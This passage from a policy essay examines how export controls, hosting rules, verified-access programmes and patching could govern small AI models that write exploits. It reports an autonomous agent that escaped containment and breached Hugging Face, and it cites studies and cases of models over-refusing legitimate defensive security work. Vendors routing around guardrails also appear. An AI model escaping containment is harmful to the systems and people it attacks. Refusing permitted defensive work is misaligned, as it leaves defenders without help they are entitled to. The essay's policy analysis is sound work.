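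A definition based on purpose would not cover capable general models that developers never designed for hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A compute threshold would cover that model only if its training had used enough operations to reach it. Governments would have to test the leading open models individually, which is feasible because there are few of them.

The proposed rule would also apply to Outflank, which built Dante for authorised testing. Dante is a model for evading security software, so it correctly falls within the definition. But no description of the model can distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who downloads the same weights.

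## Who a rule could exempt and where it could be enforced

Even a good definition of a small cyber model needs exemptions that depend on who is involved and why. The 2017 Wassenaar exemptions, for example, cover technology shared with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident. Their drafters were thinking of reports and conversations, but a model is different because it remains useful after the flaw is fixed.

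### What counts as defensive sharing

The exemptions carry over most easily to a model's output. If a model explains how to get past the Japanese router's protections, the researcher in Chicago can send that explanation to the manufacturer without a licence, just as if a person had written it. Exploits are not controlled, whether a person or a model writes them.

Evaluation results need more care because, although nobody can learn to attack a machine from a score such as PrivEsc-LLM's 93 percent, the logs behind it may contain complete attacks. The old exemption covers those logs if they go to the people who maintain the attacked software. It fits badly if they go to a government testing institute or the model's developer, who may have no software flaw to repair. A rule for models should name both as permitted recipients. It should also exempt reports of jailbreaks, since it is unclear whether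 a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the old definition.

Training data is a harder case. Exploit samples are uncontrolled, but unpublished explanations of how they work can be controlled technology. A defender who collects a thousand such explanations to train a model isn't trying to resolve any one flaw. Akin Gump reads the American definition of vulnerability disclosure to include searching for flaws and testing them, which might cover data for a model that finds flaws. But BIS excludes sharing for general research with people who aren't responsible for the repair, so a company that relied on Akin Gump's reading would be taking a legal risk.

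Model weights are the worst fit for the incident-response exemption, which covers "necessary information" about an incident. People can usually explain an attack without handing over a model that writes exploits. If weights count as software, the exemption doesn't cover them at all. An explanation of one flaw also loses most of its value to attackers once owners have installed the patch, while a model may work against other products.

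### One security team in three countries

Suppose an American router company has security staff in Chicago and Bengaluru and hires a private testing firm in Shanghai. The Chicago office collects unpublished explanations of past exploits. The Bengaluru office fine-tunes an open seven-billion-parameter model on them to write exploits, so that the company can tell which suspected flaws in its routers are real. The Shanghai firm uses the model to test new devices before they go on sale.

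If the company keeps the model private, the existing control-list entries would probably cover it. The table shows how the American rules would then apply.

| Transfer | American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Open base model, downloaded in Bengaluru | No, because it is published |
| Unpublished explanations, sent from Chicago to Bengaluru as training data | No, because the ACE licence exception covers India |
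| Fine-tuned weights, sent from Chicago to the Shanghai firm for general testing | Yes |
| The same weights, sent to help the firm fix a flaw it is responsible for | No, because ACE covers disclosure to private recipients in China |
| The same weights, shown to the firm's Chinese engineer during a visit to Chicago | No, because ACE allows deemed exports to private individuals |

The staff in Bengaluru could qualify as recipients under the disclosure exemption, because BIS's examples include corporate defence teams and product developers. But their purpose does not qualify, because they want to improve a model rather than resolve a particular flaw. They can receive the data without a licence only because ACE's terms for India are lenient. ACE would also cover the Shanghai firm if it were a subsidiary of the American company.

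ACE is an American exception, so it doesn't help when the Bengaluru office sends the finished weights to Chicago. India applies its own version of the Wassenaar list and could require a licence. American rules can also apply to a product made abroad with controlled American technology, but the exemptions don't provide a way to measure how much of a model comes from its training documents.

If the Shanghai firm receives the weights to fix one flaw, it also gets a general tool for attacking routers, and the definition of vulnerability disclosure doesn't require it to delete the copy after the repair. The company could instead keep the weights in Chicago and let the firm use the model remotely. Under BIS's older advice on cloud software, remote use would not be an export, although some of the model's answers might be controlled technology.

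A better exemption for weights and training data would cover a defensive project as a whole. Once the company had recorded who was on the team, which systems they had permission to test and where they stored the model, team members could share material across borders. Sharing the weights with anyone else would require new permission. Reports of flaws should stay exempt without such a record, because many come from independent researchers, who may have no company to keep one.

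### The training run

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to involve cloud companies in enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule before abandoning it. BIS warned the companies that they might be aiding a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model that then left the country without a licence. It expected them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

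Small models make enforcement through cloud companies impractical. BIS's remote-access controls of November 2026 start at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, while eight H100s could finish PrivEsc-LLM's final training run in under seven hours. A cloud company would have to inspect the training data of nearly every small customer to notice a job of that size. Defenders would have to reveal their notes on unpatched flaws to the company, and an attacker could avoid the inspection by buying a few chips.

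Training records are more useful afterwards, as evidence of what the developer built the model to do. A rule could require developers of attack models to keep these records and produce them on request, without anyone monitoring the training.

### Publication and open weights

Publishing a model's weights usually takes them outside American export law, however dangerous the model is. The AI Diffusion Rule kept this exclusion. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the rule largely symbolic, partly for that reason.

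This criticism goes too far, because the rule would have covered the private weights of future leading models. But the criticism would be fair if it were made of an export control on small cyber models, because a developer could escape that control by posting the model online.

If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result to itself, the exclusion for published models doesn't apply, and a control-list entry can cover the new model. A developer that gives weights only to people it has vetted, or forbids recipients to share copies, may also lose the exclusion, because the law requires unrestricted availability. Developers therefore have a perverse incentive to release without restrictions, as sellers of testing tools did under the 2013 text.

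The United States already controls some published encryption software and gun-making files, so it could do the same for models trained specifically to attack. The control would have to apply before the first upload, perhaps through a short notice period in which officials could object. It would bind only developers within reach of American law. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that small open models with good scaffolds undercut both access limits and export controls. The article overstates AISLE's results by treating them as a reproduction of Mythos Preview's discoveries, but it is right that nobody can stop people from using weights they already have.

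Defenders have good reasons to want open weights. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts Dante. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report, says the intruder was an agent built with OpenAI technology that had escaped containment.

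Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident. An American ban on publication would not have stopped the Chinese company Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2, but it could leave American defenders even more dependent on foreign models.

### Model-hosting sites

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model or let the model's publisher approve each download. These powers come mainly from the site's own terms, since export law generally doesn't cover published weights. Such sites could adopt a policy like that of GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. Since 2021, GitHub has explicitly allowed exploits posted for research, but it may restrict an exploit used in an ongoing attack through its service.

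Deleting a small model does little once people have copied it. At two bytes per parameter, Dante's weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find, and it could limit copying in the first hours after an upload.

The site would also have to decide which models to remove. If a government made it liable for every attack model, it would probably delete anything that looked suspicious, including tools for analysing malware or checking repairs, because testing each model properly would take far too long. A duty to respond to specific, documented complaints would be more realistic and would give the model's publisher a chance to reply.

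### Paid hosted access

Providers have much more control over models that stay on their own servers. They can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. The government's authority is less certain, as the dispute over Lutnick's June letter showed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control-list entry with technical criteria, instead of writing to individual companies, so that all developers would know which models worried the government.

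The large developers have built their own licensing systems, which differed sharply in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan for wide access after identity checks with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The systems have since become more alike, although some models remain closed to most users. In September, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public.

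The table summarises the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and in the guide to Daybreak, the equivalent programme from OpenAI.

| Level of access | Main uses | Open to individuals? | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Yes | Two-day target |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | No | Two-week target, with reviews running late |
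| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | No | No target, and the US government takes part |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Yes | Case by case |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Not through the normal process | Case by case |

These checks can separate users who make identical requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for an exploit for a published flaw in web software. By default, GPT-5.5 refused. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users who had passed stronger checks, would also run it.

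The terms favour established organisations. The researcher in Chicago could apply for Anthropic's Defense level, which covers checking whether a flaw is real, but would need the Red Team level to develop exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers, among other evidence, to reach that level. Daybreak Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Wassenaar exemptions, by contrast, don't depend on the size or reputation of whoever reports a flaw.

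Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and may ask for a live selfie. It normally keeps data from everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse. Work for clients needs separate approval, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in products for customers. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms, from October, also listed reasons the company might refuse an organisation, including the risk that a government could compel access and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. Export officials consider similar questions, but an applicant whom Anthropic rejects cannot appeal under a licensing law.

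### Refusals and delays

The best measurements of refusals come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent for requests to analyse malware. The models refused no requests to analyse logs.

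The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, against 11.6 percent of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to leave the authorisation out, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The models had some reason to be suspicious, because an attacker can claim permission too. This supports checking identity outside the conversation, but the figures don't measure how often current models refuse.

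The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual cases. In November a developer wrote in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that Claude had found one flaw in the developer's own product before its safeguards stopped it. The developer objected to waiting days for approval and handing over a passport or identity card with no guarantee of success. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a better experience, in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved access within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work and a link to a known organisation helped, but a newcomer may have neither.

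InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports practitioners' accounts that even verified users could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, NCC Group's chief scientist, explained that testers often can't confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, does its vulnerability research on local models partly because a leaked flaw can be worth millions of dollars. It wants secrecy for commercial reasons, and the flaws it buys may go to government hackers instead of the manufacturer, so not everyone who complains about safeguards is a defender.

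These cases suggest that strict safeguards move some work to models without them, though they don't show how common long delays are. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are responding to refusals by combining several models and running open ones themselves. When defenders switch, the provider can no longer see that legitimate activity, and attackers can switch too without applying to anyone.

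### The person who uses the model

Governments can also regulate the use or the user without classifying the model itself. SIPRI describes "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted software or technology meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The EU's rule on unlisted surveillance tools and the consent test in ACE also depend on how someone will use an item.

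These controls work best when an exporter can question its customer. The router company can ask the Shanghai firm how it plans to use the model, but Outflank can't question everyone who downloads Dante. The American end-use rules generally don't apply to published weights anyway, because the regulations as a whole don't cover them.

A government can target the developer instead. In July 2026 Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations after a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models. An Entity List designation could cut Moonshot off from American technology, but it would not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Broader sanctions might make American companies afraid to use Moonshot's models, including for defence.

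Criminal law can take into account whether the user had permission. It lets a penetration tester use Dante on a client's network and punishes someone who uses it to break into a hospital's network. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* describes prosecuting the user rather than restricting the tool as Washington's standing doctrine, and Symantec made a similar case in 2016.

Prosecuting attackers avoids punishing defenders, but it is a poor way to stop a determined foreign group. Prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and they have to identify the attacker, who may live in a country that won't extradite. Someone running a small model at home also leaves no record with an AI company.

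### Repairing flaws faster

Another approach is to focus mainly on fixing the flaws themselves. Moussouris argues that flaws don't disappear when safeguards make them harder to find, so governments should give defenders wide access to the best models and help them make repairs. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that, according to Moussouris, is meant to coordinate scanning, confirm findings and decide which repairs are most urgent. This approach doesn't require defining a cyber model, and attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw whichever model they use.

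Palo Alto Networks told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). But people still have to confirm such findings, write fixes that don't break anything else and persuade customers to install them. A volunteer who maintains a free program may not have time for even a fraction of that work.

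The main weakness is that repairs take time, while attacks can follow at once. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. OpenAI suggests that network companies block likely attacks, for example with new firewall rules, while repairs are made. This can protect websites whose traffic passes through those companies, but it may miss variations of an attack and doesn't protect devices outside their networks.

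A short delay in attackers' access to a new model can therefore be useful if defenders get the model early and use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Automatic updates would help the owners of newer routers. Many older routers no longer receive patches, and their owners will stay exposed until they replace them.
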